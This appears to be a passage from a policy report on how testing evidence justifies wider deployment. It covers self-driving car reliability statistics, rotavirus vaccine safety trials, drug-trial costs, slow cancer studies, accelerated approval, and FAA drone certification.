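All this assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that an assessor who doubts independence and starts with too little confidence in the system can become less confident as trials without failures accumulate. In some cases, a record with no failures is less reassuring than one with a few. This may be because strongly correlated trials could also produce a long run without failures, whereas isolated failures suggest that the trials are independent.

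### Confidence bootstrapping

An assessor may be able to let a car drive for another month without showing that it will be safe for its whole life. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method for this called confidence bootstrapping, which the reliability researchers Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed. Assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to predict the chance of harm over a limited period ahead, and let the car operate for that period if the chance is low enough. If nothing goes wrong, the longer record supports a longer period next time.

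A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's failures are too rare to matter over the whole programme, and knows nothing about its failure rate otherwise. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the lowest value that this expression takes for any failure rate x:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n]

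A car with a very high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate will probably not fail soon. The worst case is a car that fails about once in the distance it has already driven. The risk therefore depends on how far the car will drive next compared with how far it has driven so far.

| Length of the next period | Highest chance of a failure during it |
|---|---|
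| One-tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |
| Half of the record so far | 1.6% |
| Equal to the record so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |

A developer that accepts a 2.6% risk of failure at each stage can double its total mileage each time, going from 1,000 miles to about a million in ten stages. But the 2.6% applies only to the next stage and assumes that the earlier ones went well. Before the first stage, the chance of a failure somewhere in the programme could still be as high as 10%, because the assessor began with that much doubt.

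The first stage has no earlier record, so its risk could also be 10%, however short it is. Safety drivers and low speeds are most useful here because they limit the harm from a failure. California's successive permits follow the same logic up to commercial use. The state then allows a much larger step, because fleet size is not among the seven changes that require new testing. According to the table, a car with 100,000 failure-free test miles could have up to a 7.3% chance of a failure in its next million miles, compared with 2.6% in its next 100,000. The DMV can later limit the fleet if problems appear.

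Bootstrapping also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next, which they rarely do.

### Why old evidence stops helping

To apply a record from before a change to the situation after it, an assessor needs some belief about how the two situations compare. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the belief that the new one is "no worse than" the old. In their example of a car moving from winter to summer driving, the assessor is 90% confident of this.

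They report that with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises from 84.4% with no winter record to 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor still has a 10% doubt about the comparison itself. In the least favourable case, that doubt concerns a car that is excellent in winter but unacceptable in summer. Such a car would have a perfect winter record however far it drove, so winter driving could not rule it out.

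The published confidence levels look somewhat high. With no winter record, the problem reduces to the single-system formula, which gives 82.7% instead of the published 84.4%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, confidence could be about 85% instead of 89.9% under a belief that the paper's stated assumptions allow. The argument for a limit does not depend on the exact figures.

The finding suggests that a developer with a long record should run new trials or gather better evidence about the change, because more of the old driving will not help. It also casts doubt on giving trucks one-for-one credit for miles in other states. Once the DMV accepts that conditions in Texas are comparable, 400,000 miles there count as much toward the minimum as 400,000 in California. A cautious assessor would discount the Texas miles because the comparison might be wrong.

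The winter and summer example keeps the software fixed, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite related studies of cars after changes that developers believe are improvements. One found that operation before the change could strengthen the safety case when there was little data from after it. Old miles are therefore most useful just after an update, when the developer has little data on the new software.

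### Whether the new version is no worse

The approach assumes that the change did no harm, which driving can rarely confirm. Suppose a new version of Waymo's software matches the existing record of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company wants to show that it is no more than 20% worse. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would need to drive about 230 million miles to show this with 95% confidence and 80% power. That would take more than a year at the company's mid-2026 pace, and Waymo would have released other versions long before then.

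A developer could instead cite its record of past updates. To be 95% confident that fewer than one update in ten makes the car more dangerous, it would need 29 consecutive updates that did not. It would also have to detect any harmful update, which again requires measuring small differences. Replaying old recordings and simulating known hazards can catch many mistakes before release, though mainly foreseeable ones.

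The evidence for the seasonal comparison has a similar gap. The researchers base their 90% confidence on adverse conditions making up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. This difference should mean fewer failures in summer, but only if the car handles adverse conditions about as well in both seasons. If all failures happen in adverse conditions, a car that failed 56% more often in adverse summer scenarios than in adverse winter ones would have the same overall failure rate in both seasons. Low sun or heavier traffic in summer might cause that.

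The argument for counting old miles is stronger when the part that prevents harm has not changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a car whose learned driving software changes often but whose simple emergency stop does not. If the emergency stop prevents most crashes, the overall crash rate might stay roughly constant through many updates, and old miles would remain good evidence. This argument is incomplete because new driving software can make new kinds of mistake, including some that the emergency stop was not built to catch.

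Comparing versions also requires detailed records of what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that gave only the total, four failures, would look the same if all four had been missed hazards. They found that this missing detail could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors tried to be cautious. An update could likewise leave the total unchanged while replacing harmless failures with dangerous ones.

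California now requires companies to report the cause, time and place of each system failure during tests with a driver, which should make this kind of comparison easier. Companies must also report monthly mileage for each test vehicle, but not broken down by software version, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for each version or check whether the latest one is worse.

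## Vaccine and drug trials and what large or slow studies cost

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug or vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence from clinical trials and approved it. A clinical trial is a whole study, so this report counts each person who receives the product as one trial, just as it counts each mile of driving. Some clinical trials have to be large because the harm is rare, and others have to be slow because the benefit takes years to appear. Rotavirus vaccines are the best-documented case of very large clinical trials, and cancer drugs provide evidence about how slow ones affect what companies develop.

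### Why RotaShield's trials could not settle the risk

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and is a leading cause of fatal gastroenteritis in young children worldwide. The first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, received its US licence on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, the authorities had received 15 reports of intussusception among vaccinated infants, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* from CDC, the US public health agency. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, and some infants need surgery. CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine that October.

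In clinical trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccine group, but six cases are not strong evidence that the vaccine raised the risk. The vaccine group was more than twice as large, so even if the vaccine had no effect, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would occur in that group. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* explains that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and experts recommended watching for it once the vaccine was in use.

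Investigators later put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. A vaccine with that risk would cause, on average, one extra case among 10,054 infants, and would have a 37% chance of causing none.

Even the 15 reports were weak evidence by themselves. CDC estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then. At a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, chance would produce about 14 cases in the week after a dose. The count was worrying mainly because doctors report only some of the cases they see. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared infants who had had intussusception with similar infants who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The paper estimated that a national vaccination programme would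 cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants.

### How the next study came to need 70,000 infants

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Merck continued, but it had to look for intussusception before approval. By the rule of three, 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case would show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Since some infants get intussusception without any vaccine, the study also needed a placebo group of about the same size.

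*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck staff, describes how the company set the size of the trial. Merck assumed the background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year and counted cases for about six weeks after each of three doses, allowing for some overlap between doses. With 60,000 infants, it expected only eight cases across the two groups.

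The analysis then depends on how those few cases divide. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, and the groups are the same size, the chance that any given case comes from the vaccine group is:

π = R / (1 + R)

The probability that a case is in the vaccine group, π, is one-half for a harmless vaccine and 10/11 for one that raises the risk tenfold. Merck had to show with 95% confidence that the relative risk, R, was no higher than 10. If there were eight cases, no more than four could be in the vaccine group. If the evidence fell short after 60,000 infants, Merck would enrol another 10,000 at a time, up to a total of 100,000.

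The study also had rules for stopping early, which made it less lenient than its limit of a tenfold increase suggests. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it occurred, and could recommend stopping once the cases showed a statistically significant increase in risk, either over six weeks or in the first week after a dose. For example, the six-week rule would have applied if the first six cases had all been in the vaccine group.

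The first-week rule was much more sensitive to a vaccine like RotaShield, because the risk was highest soon after a dose. Among 35,000 vaccinated infants, an extra case per 10,000 means three or four extra cases. These would be hard to notice over six weeks, when the vaccine group would have about five cases anyway, but would stand out in the first week, when it would have about one. Three cases in that week with none in the placebo group would have been enough to stop the study.

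Merck's statisticians simulated the rules 10,000 times for each of several levels of risk. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a false alarm. A vaccine with six times the background risk would almost certainly have triggered a stop. When they simulated RotaShield's pattern of risk, the chance of a stop was 85% or 91%, depending on which earlier estimate they used.

Sixty thousand infants were not enough, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. A conventional study with a fixed size would have needed about 85,000. But Merck could not know in advance when its study would end or what it would cost, which made it harder to decide when to build a factory. The study took four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose and lost track of fewer than one infant in 1,000. The result depended on about a dozen cases, so losing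 track of even a few infants would have mattered.

GlaxoSmithKline tested its own vaccine, Rotarix, on 63,225 infants in Latin America and Finland. The table gives the results of both studies, with RotaShield's for comparison. The RotaTeq counts come from *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006), and the Rotarix counts come from *A New Rotavirus Vaccine*.

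| Vaccine | Infants in the vaccine group | Infants in the placebo group | Cases after vaccine | Cases after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, before approval | 10,054 | 4,633 | 5 | 1 |
| RotaTeq, within 42 days of a dose | 34,035 | 34,003 | 6 | 5 |
| Rotarix, within 31 days of a dose | 31,673 | 31,552 | 6 | 7 |

After adjusting for the repeated checks, the researchers estimated RotaTeq's relative risk at 1.6, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 6.4. The study therefore met its target but did not rule out that the vaccine tripled the risk. It measured the benefit much more precisely because rotavirus is common. RotaTeq cut hospitalizations and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

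### What later monitoring found

Both vaccines carry a small risk of intussusception. NEJM Journal Watch reports one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in several countries, mostly in the week after vaccination. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* describes US data in which Rotarix caused an estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000. That estimate is about half the figure usually given for RotaShield, but it is based on only six cases. The same researchers found no significant increase for RotaTeq.

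The large studies were unlikely to find a risk this small. A two-group study would need about 400,000 infants to detect an excess of 5.3 per 100,000 with 95% confidence and 80% power, even if it counted only cases in the week after each dose. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pools 25 clinical trials but still has only 200,594 participants, about half as many. There were 11 cases within 31 days among those vaccinated and 9 among those who received a placebo. At one to six extra cases per 100,000, the vaccines would have added between one and six cases to the vaccinated group, the larger of the two, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

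Ordinary use provided the remaining evidence, and the harm it revealed was small next to the benefit. In Mexico and Brazil, Rotarix caused about one case of intussusception for every 51,000 to 68,000 infants, according to MDedge's *New rotavirus vaccine raises intussusception risk*. That amounted to 96 extra hospitalizations and 5 deaths a year in the two countries, while the vaccine prevented more than 80,000 hospitalizations and 1,300 deaths.

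These figures also suggest that the wait for a safer vaccine led to preventable deaths. RotaShield's risk of 1 in 10,000 is five to seven times higher, so a similar programme with RotaShield might have caused 25 to 35 deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil. If it had protected children about as well, it would still have prevented many times more deaths than it caused. But the US withdrawal ended its prospects everywhere, and no new vaccine reached the US market until 2006. Withdrawing it was easier to defend in the United States, where far fewer children die of rotavirus. The acceptable rate of harm depends on what happens without the product, so a benchmark that suits one country may be wrong for another.

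### What pivotal trials cost and who pays

The FDA bases its approvals on a few large studies called pivotal trials. Companies rarely disclose what these trials cost, so researchers have estimated it with software that the industry uses to price trials. The table covers 225 pivotal trials of the 101 new drugs that the FDA approved for treatment from 2015 to 2017.

| Item | Median estimate | Range for the middle half |
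|---|---|---|
| One pivotal trial | $19 million | $12 million to $33 million |
| All pivotal trials for one drug | $48 million | $20 million to $102 million |
| One patient | $41,413 | $29,894 to $75,047 |
| One visit to a clinic | $3,685 | $2,640 to $5,498 |

The number of patients affects the cost most, followed by the number of visits. Cancer studies cost about $100,000 per patient and skin studies about $25,000. According to AJMC's *More Than 100-Fold Cost Differences Found for Pivotal Trials*, an earlier analysis of 138 of these studies also found higher costs when researchers measured how patients fared instead of a surrogate outcome. The estimates leave out the cost of the drug and the company's own staff. At the median price per visit, three vaccination visits for each of 70,000 infants would cost about $770 million. This probably overstates what Merck paid, since giving an infant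 an oral vaccine takes much less work than treating a cancer patient.

A trial patient costs far more than a test mile, but drug trials need far fewer patients than driving tests need miles. The typical drug's pivotal trials cost less than a tenth of the $550 million that 275 million miles would cost at a taxi fare of $2 a mile. They are also a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Among 63 new drugs for which companies disclosed enough to estimate it, the median investment was $985 million. That figure includes spending on failed drugs and a 10.5% annual return to investors while they waited. At that rate, $1 spent at the start of a study has to return $1.35 by the end if the study takes three years, and $6.03 if it takes 18.

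Companies pay for most pivotal trials. Industry funded 75% of randomized trials in lung, breast and digestive cancers, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* cites a figure of about 90% for studies of drugs for common cancers published in major journals, including studies that industry only partly funded. Public bodies such as the US National Cancer Institute fund much of the rest. Companies also cover part of the cost of FDA review, through a fee of more than $4 million for a typical new drug application.

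Patients, insurers and public health programmes repay these costs through the price of the drug. A patent keeps competitors out for 20 years from filing, and during that time the company can charge well above the cost of manufacture. Since 1984, US law has also given qualifying companies an extra half-year of patent life for every year in clinical trials, up to five years, provided that the total after approval does not exceed 14 years. Future buyers therefore pay for longer testing through a longer period of high prices.

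Trial participants also take on risk. Half of the infants in Merck's study received a placebo and went without protection from rotavirus, and the other half received a vaccine whose safety was uncertain. Their parents had agreed to this on a consent form that the FDA's advisers had asked Merck to revise so that it explained the risk properly.

### Why a slow study can put a company off

A vaccine study can be very large and still finish in four years. A study of whether a drug extends life may take much longer if the patients would have lived for many years without the drug. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two studies of prostate cancer treatments. The study of advanced cancer, funded by a company, followed patients for about a year and took three years in all. The study of early cancer, funded by the National Cancer Institute, followed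 patients for about nine years and took 18.

Companies usually patent a drug before they test it on people, so every year of testing leaves one year less in which to sell it without competition. Suppose that a drug reaches the market t years after the patent, which lasts T years. A year of sales loses value the further away it is, because money is worth more sooner and because a better drug may replace this one. If each year is worth δ times as much as the one before, the share of the drug's total useful life that falls under the patent is:

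share = 1 − δ^(T − t)

Companies may also be more impatient than society is, perhaps because managers want quick results. Budish and colleagues model this by multiplying the company's yearly discount by a further factor η, which is below 1 for an impatient company. The share, as the company values it, becomes:

share = [(1 − δ) / (1 − ηδ)] × [η^t − η^T × δ^(T − t)]

The table applies both formulas to a 20-year patent, with illustrative values of 0.95 for δ and, for the impatient company, 0.95 for η.

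| Years from patent to sale | Company as patient as society | More impatient company |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 or more | 0% | 0% |

Society also wants a good drug sooner. The distortion occurs because a long study reduces the company's reward faster than it reduces the drug's value to society.

### The evidence from cancer drugs

This theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the drugs that companies decided not to develop. Budish and colleagues therefore used patients' survival to predict how long a study would have to be. They matched a National Cancer Institute register of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long US patients lived, dividing patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread.

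Nearly 12,000 studies were of cancers that had spread to distant organs, which about 10% of patients survived for five years. About 6,000 were of cancers that had not spread, which about 70% survived for five years, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer studies. The pattern was similar when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

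This correlation has possible explanations other than study length. Early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas for treatment, or dying patients might be willing to pay more. To isolate the effect of study length, the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where doctors can tell fairly quickly whether a treatment is working by counting blood cells and examining bone marrow. The FDA accepts such measures in place of survival. In the researchers' sample, it based 92% of its approvals for blood cancers on them, compared with 53% for other cancers.

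Blood cancers did not show the shortage of studies for patients with long survival, though they should have if science or demand explained it. Blood cancers with higher survival had, if anything, more studies, and at a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more studies than other cancers. The two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of studies where patients died quickly and a surrogate would save little time. This makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to research, since that advantage should also appear among patients with short survival.

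Budish and colleagues also estimated that shortening the wait by a year would raise research investment by between 7% and 23%. A public body interested only in patients' welfare would also do more research if results came sooner, so this estimate doesn't show that companies invest too little. The researchers therefore compared publicly and privately funded studies. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded studies fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded ones fell by a further 4.4 percentage points, which made the private decline about half as steep again as the public one. (The paper gives the difference as 35% because it divides by the private decline.) Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 studies that ran longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

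Cancer prevention shows the same pattern on a small scale. By 2011, the FDA had approved six drugs or types of vaccine to prevent cancer. Two were backed by studies funded mainly with public money, and the other four relied on surrogate outcomes. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, instead of waiting for cancers to develop.

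### How far to trust the cancer results

The comparison of public and private funding is the weakest part of the evidence. About half of the studies had no recorded sponsor. Public funders may also have chosen long studies because companies had not done them. If so, the gap would exaggerate the difference in how public and private funders respond to delay, though it would still suggest too little private investment. Some public studies may be long for administrative reasons. *Trial Sponsorship and Time to Reporting* finds that industry-funded cancer trials report sooner even after allowing for surrogate endpoints, while networks of cooperating research centres tend to be slower.

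*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents its data as contradicting Budish and colleagues, but data on which cancers companies studied do not refute their result. Companies in the sample mostly sponsored studies of breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients with three of these often live for many years. But these cancers are also very common, which makes drugs for them profitable. Budish and colleagues accounted for the number of patients and compared early and late stages of the same cancer.

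They could not tell whether patents or impatience mattered more. The best remedy depends on the answer, because starting the patent term when the drug goes on sale would correct only the part of the problem that patents cause. Public subsidies or valid surrogates would help in either case.

The amount of life lost to slow studies is also very uncertain. The researchers estimated that US cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total if other cancers had seen the same progress as blood cancers. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate covers the whole loss from slow studies, including the part that no change in companies' incentives could remove.

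### When a surrogate can replace survival

A surrogate is useful only if changing it also changes the outcome patients care about. Lowering blood pressure or cholesterol reduces heart disease, so companies have used these measures to bring many drugs to market without waiting to count heart attacks. The US government paid for the decades-long Framingham Heart Study, which identified both as major risk factors. No company had much reason to fund such a study, because its competitors could use the results too.

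A prostate cancer drug could lower levels of a protein called PSA without extending anyone's life, because PSA tends to rise with the extent of the disease but does not make the cancer spread. Many cancer studies now measure the time until the tumour grows, which *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* describes as very often not a valid surrogate for survival. Budish and colleagues found that extra research on blood cancers was associated with real gains in survival, but only 12% of randomized trials in these cancers use survival as their main measure, compared with 35% for solid tumours. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* identifies this as a serious concern. Trials of self-driving cars that measure near misses raise the same question, since fewer near misses might not mean fewer serious crashes.

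### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company can start selling the drug, but it must run another study to confirm that the drug helps patients. If that study fails or never happens, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Patients with few other options get drugs years earlier, but some take and pay for drugs that do not work.

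This arrangement reverses the company's incentive. Before approval, each month of delay costs it sales, but afterwards the remaining study only costs it money and might end those sales. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that confirmatory studies were incomplete for 104 of the 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval. For 35 of those, at least one study had passed its planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue studies, so taxpayers were paying for treatments whose benefit companies had not yet confirmed.

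*Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* argues that accelerated approval lowered the standard of evidence, because measures such as tumour shrinkage show that a drug has an effect but not, reliably, that patients live longer or better. The problem gets worse when follow-up studies are late. Some delays are understandable, because fewer patients will join a study in which they might not receive the drug once they can get it from their doctor.

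Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have the confirmatory study under way before approval, when patients are easier to recruit and the company still needs the agency's consent. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency proposed that a study should normally count as under way only if it had begun enrolling patients and had a realistic completion date. The reform makes it harder for companies to postpone the evidence indefinitely, but it doesn't make a poor surrogate more reliable. Many survival studies also take longer than the four years since the law passed.

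### Where the comparison with autonomous systems fails

The same statistics apply to rare harms in vaccine trials and in driving, but vaccine researchers have some advantages. Infants' outcomes are closer to independent, because one infant's bowel obstruction does not make another's more likely. Researchers can also randomly assign some infants to a placebo group at the same time and in the same clinics, which gives a fairer comparison than police records of human drivers.

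A vaccine stays the same after approval. Merck and US agencies planned to follow about 134,000 more infants after RotaTeq went on sale, and the results could be added to those from the 35,000 who received it in the original study. Frequent software updates make it harder to add up a self-driving car's miles in this way.

By law, a drug company cannot sell a drug until its studies are done, so slow evidence can lead it to drop a project or choose another disease. The developer of an autonomous system can often start selling first. California's 50,000 test miles delay a robotaxi company much less than an 18-year cancer study delays a drug maker. When evidence is slow to gather, such a developer is more likely to release the system without it than to withhold the system. Budish and colleagues' result would apply more directly if the law required proof of safety before sale. Developers might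 then avoid systems whose harms take longest to measure, even when those systems would be the most useful.

Accelerated approval more closely resembles how companies release autonomous systems today, but it still requires a drug maker to complete substantial studies first and commit to finishing the rest. In most US states, a robotaxi company has no equivalent duty to show by a certain date that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Drug makers also have patents to help them recover the cost of their studies. A self-driving company may patent part of its system, but the patent can't stop competitors from benefiting from public confidence that such cars can be safe.

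## Staged rollouts of delivery drones and humanoid robots

Unlike a drug company, a robot maker can start selling before it has finished its main studies. In a staged rollout, it starts where a failure would do little harm, then expands to larger groups or harder, riskier settings, with each step depending on the record of the last. Humanoid robots usually move from fenced work cells to floors shared with workers, then to public places and homes. Delivery drones start over test ranges and move on to farmland, suburbs and cities.

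| Setting | Who could get hurt | What a good record there can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced work cell | Maintenance staff | The robot rarely falls, drops things or moves unexpectedly |
| Shared factory floor | Trained workers | It rarely hits people who know how it moves |
| Public place | Passers-by, including children | It rarely hits people who are not expecting it |
| Home | Residents, guests and pets | It rarely does harm when nobody trained is watching |

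The hardest step to justify is moving a robot out of its fenced cell for the first time. A robot that has worked for a year in an empty cell has had almost no chance to hurt a bystander, so engineers have to infer that risk from a surrogate measure such as falls. If a robot falls once every 200 hours, and someone will be within its reach 5% of the time on the shared floor, it should fall near a person about once every 4,000 hours. That estimate assumes that people don't make falls more likely, which is doubtful for a robot that has to step around them.

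### The flight test for delivery drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the most explicit test for a step of this kind. To certify the design of a low-risk drone, it uses *durability and reliability testing*, in which the drone flies a required number of hours without a serious failure. *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), from ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, lists the conditions. The drone must stay below 400 feet and away from open-air crowds, with no more than 20 aircraft per pilot. Its kinetic energy can't exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, about as much as a family car has at 15 miles per hour.

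Federal Register (2022) sets out the criteria for a 53-pound delivery drone from the German company Wingcopter. The drone must complete its test flights without a failure. Failures include a crash, a loss of control, a flight outside the permitted area and an emergency landing outside the recovery area, even a parachute landing that hurts nobody. Once an aircraft has begun the test, the manufacturer must report all its flights, which must include the worst combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and temperature. The drone must not require exceptional skill to fly.

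One commenter asked what percentage of failures the FAA would accept, and the agency said none. A drone industry group wanted manufacturers to be able to find and fix the cause of a failure without restarting the count, but the FAA did not add that option. Europe's aviation regulator pointed out that a test requiring many flight hours would discourage design changes, much as a long road test would discourage updates to a self-driving car.

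### How the hours depend on the people below

The required test hours depend on the operating environment that the applicant describes, so a drone for rural farm work needs fewer than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The FAA first planned to base the test on the population density of the area where the drone would fly, but dropped the plan because density counts residents, who may not be under the route. A drone in a city might follow an empty greenway, while an industrial district with few residents might be full of people during working hours. The FAA agrees on the method with each applicant, and the published criteria don't specify a number of hours.

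A rough calculation shows why the number should rise with the people below. Suppose that a failing drone comes down at random and strikes an area A, and that D people are outdoors per unit of area. Each failure then hits D × A people on average. To keep hits below r per flight hour, the failure rate must stay below r / (D × A), and by the rule of three the drone needs this many failure-free hours:

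n = 3 × D × A / r

With a strike area of 10 square metres and a limit of one hit per million flight hours, both chosen only for illustration, the test takes 300 hours if ten people per square kilometre are outdoors. It takes 3,000 hours with 100 people per square kilometre, as there might be in a suburb, and 30,000 hours with 1,000.

The tests companies have described are at the low end of this range. Verdict reports that the FAA required Amazon's drone service to fly several hundred hours without an incident before a large rollout. According to Chain Store Age, Amazon tested its MK30 drone for 1,070 hours over more than 6,300 flights, including 360 hours of FAA certification flights. Amazon says it tested first on a tether, then in a cage, then outdoors at a site in Oregon with the FAA monitoring.

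Completing all 360 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the drone fails less than once every 120 hours. A fleet of 100 such drones, each flying five hours a day, could have about four failures a day and still be consistent with the test. The true rate may be far lower, and Amazon has other evidence, including backup controls and tests with deliberately failed motors. But the flight hours alone can't support a claim that failures are rare for a large fleet. The test does screen out very unreliable drones. A drone that fails once every 50 hours would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing, while one that fails once every 1,000 hours would pass 70% of the time.

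The Matternet M2 was the first delivery drone to receive an FAA type certificate, which approves a design. Matternet (2022) said the four-year evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the aircraft. Hogan Lovells' *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification* refers to thousands of test flights in a wide variety of conditions. Three thousand flights without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 flights. That would be useful evidence for a drone that carries medical samples between hospitals on known routes, but weak evidence for one that makes a million deliveries a year to different back gardens.

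Amazon's drone failures have also clustered. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Amazon put construction cranes and other unexpected obstacles in the way of its drones during testing. In October 2025, two MK30 drones flying one behind the other on deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane minutes apart. Because both had the same software and met the same obstacle, the second flight was hardly an independent trial.

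### Why certification took years

Flying the required hours takes much less time than the rest of certification. Three drones each flying six hours a day would finish a 360-hour test in 20 days. ASSURE followed several manufacturers through certification for 23 months and found that an early estimate of 90 days for the whole process was far too short. After two and a half years, only a few companies had reached the flight-test stage.

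The researchers report that FAA reviews of a single document sometimes took more than three months, that project managers changed, and that the agency replaced templates after companies had used them. The basis for the required flight hours also changed midway, from population density to a "reliability category", which disrupted budgets and test plans. The companies also had trouble because many had no background in aviation. Some dropped out because of the time and resources required. One manufacturer with military experience thought the burden too great for a product the FAA itself considered low risk.

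Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, applied for a certificate for its Hummingbird drone in September 2018. According to Federal Register (2024), the drone's certification criteria took effect in February 2024, more than five years later. A company in that position pays engineers and investors while it waits, without gaining any flight hours. Requiring ten times as many hours might cost less than the delay did, if the company knew the number in advance.

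Competition can instead push companies to move faster. Current and former Amazon employees told Bloomberg that the company was putting speed before safety in its drone tests (Fortune, 2022). Cheddi Skeete, a former project manager, said Amazon had fired him for raising concerns, which the company denied. Amazon paused drone deliveries in January 2025, around the time of reports about crashes at its Oregon test site. By August 2026, deliveries had resumed and the service was expanding to nearly 500 US cities (Gunn, 2026).

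### The proposed replacement

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rules were still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before the legal deadline for the final version (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The proposal would replace the traditional airworthiness certificate for these drones. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards written by industry bodies and declare that they comply, and the FAA would accept or reject the declaration. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says this would reduce costs and speed up approval. The standards, which the FAA has yet to accept, would determine whether the new tests require more evidence than the old ones.

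Part 108 would also divide places into five categories by how many people are nearby. The lowest category covers flights more than a mile from any group of ten people, and the highest covers flights within half a mile of 2,500 people, according to Pilot Institute, a flight school. An ordinary delivery permit would allow up to 100 drones in the lowest three categories. Flying near larger groups would require an operating certificate, with closer FAA oversight and a formal system for managing safety.

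This resembles a staged rollout, but each step requires better equipment and more oversight, not a fixed number of safe hours at the step below. A regulator could also make each increase in exposure depend on the safety record so far, as in confidence bootstrapping. The proposal would supply the data by requiring operators to report their flight hours and every loss of control, unplanned landing and accident that causes more than $500 in damage. A permit holder whose 100 drones each flew five hours a day would accumulate 15,000 hours in a month, about 40 times as many as Amazon flew for certification.

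The proposal would also shift some risk to other pilots. In many places, a low-flying helicopter or light aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone. Its pilot would need to buy the equipment or look out for an aircraft that is very hard to see. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026, and Ryan notes that Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

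### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots have no equivalent of the FAA's test, and their makers choose what to publish. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied most of them. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and sites that collect training data, so the number shipped is a poor measure of how many hours they work near people.

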